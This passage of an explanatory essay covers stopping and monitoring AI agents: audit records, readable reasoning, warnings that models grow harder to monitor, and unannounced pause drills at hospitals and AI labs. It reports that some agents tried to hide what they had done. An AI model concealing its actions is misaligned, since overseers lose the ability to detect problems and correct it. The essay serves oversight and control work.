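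A brake is also useless if nobody notices the problem in time. OpenAI had to go back through months of its agents' activity to find out whom they had affected, and NPR reports that some agents tried to hide what they had done. Nadella's tamper-proof records may therefore matter more than the brake. He also insists that people be able to read a model's reasoning, although he accepts that it may not accurately reflect what the model is doing. Korbak and colleagues warn that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, and that developers should not make them harder still to monitor while relying on monitoring for safety. An overseer who can stop a model but can no longer tell when to stop it is in much the same position as Spokane's managers before they learned of the unknown queue.

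An organization can test its means of stopping an AI system by using it. A hospital could pause an agent without warning on an ordinary weekday, time how long it takes to stop, and check the state of each patient's orders afterward. An AI developer could do the same during a test run, with an outside evaluator choosing when.
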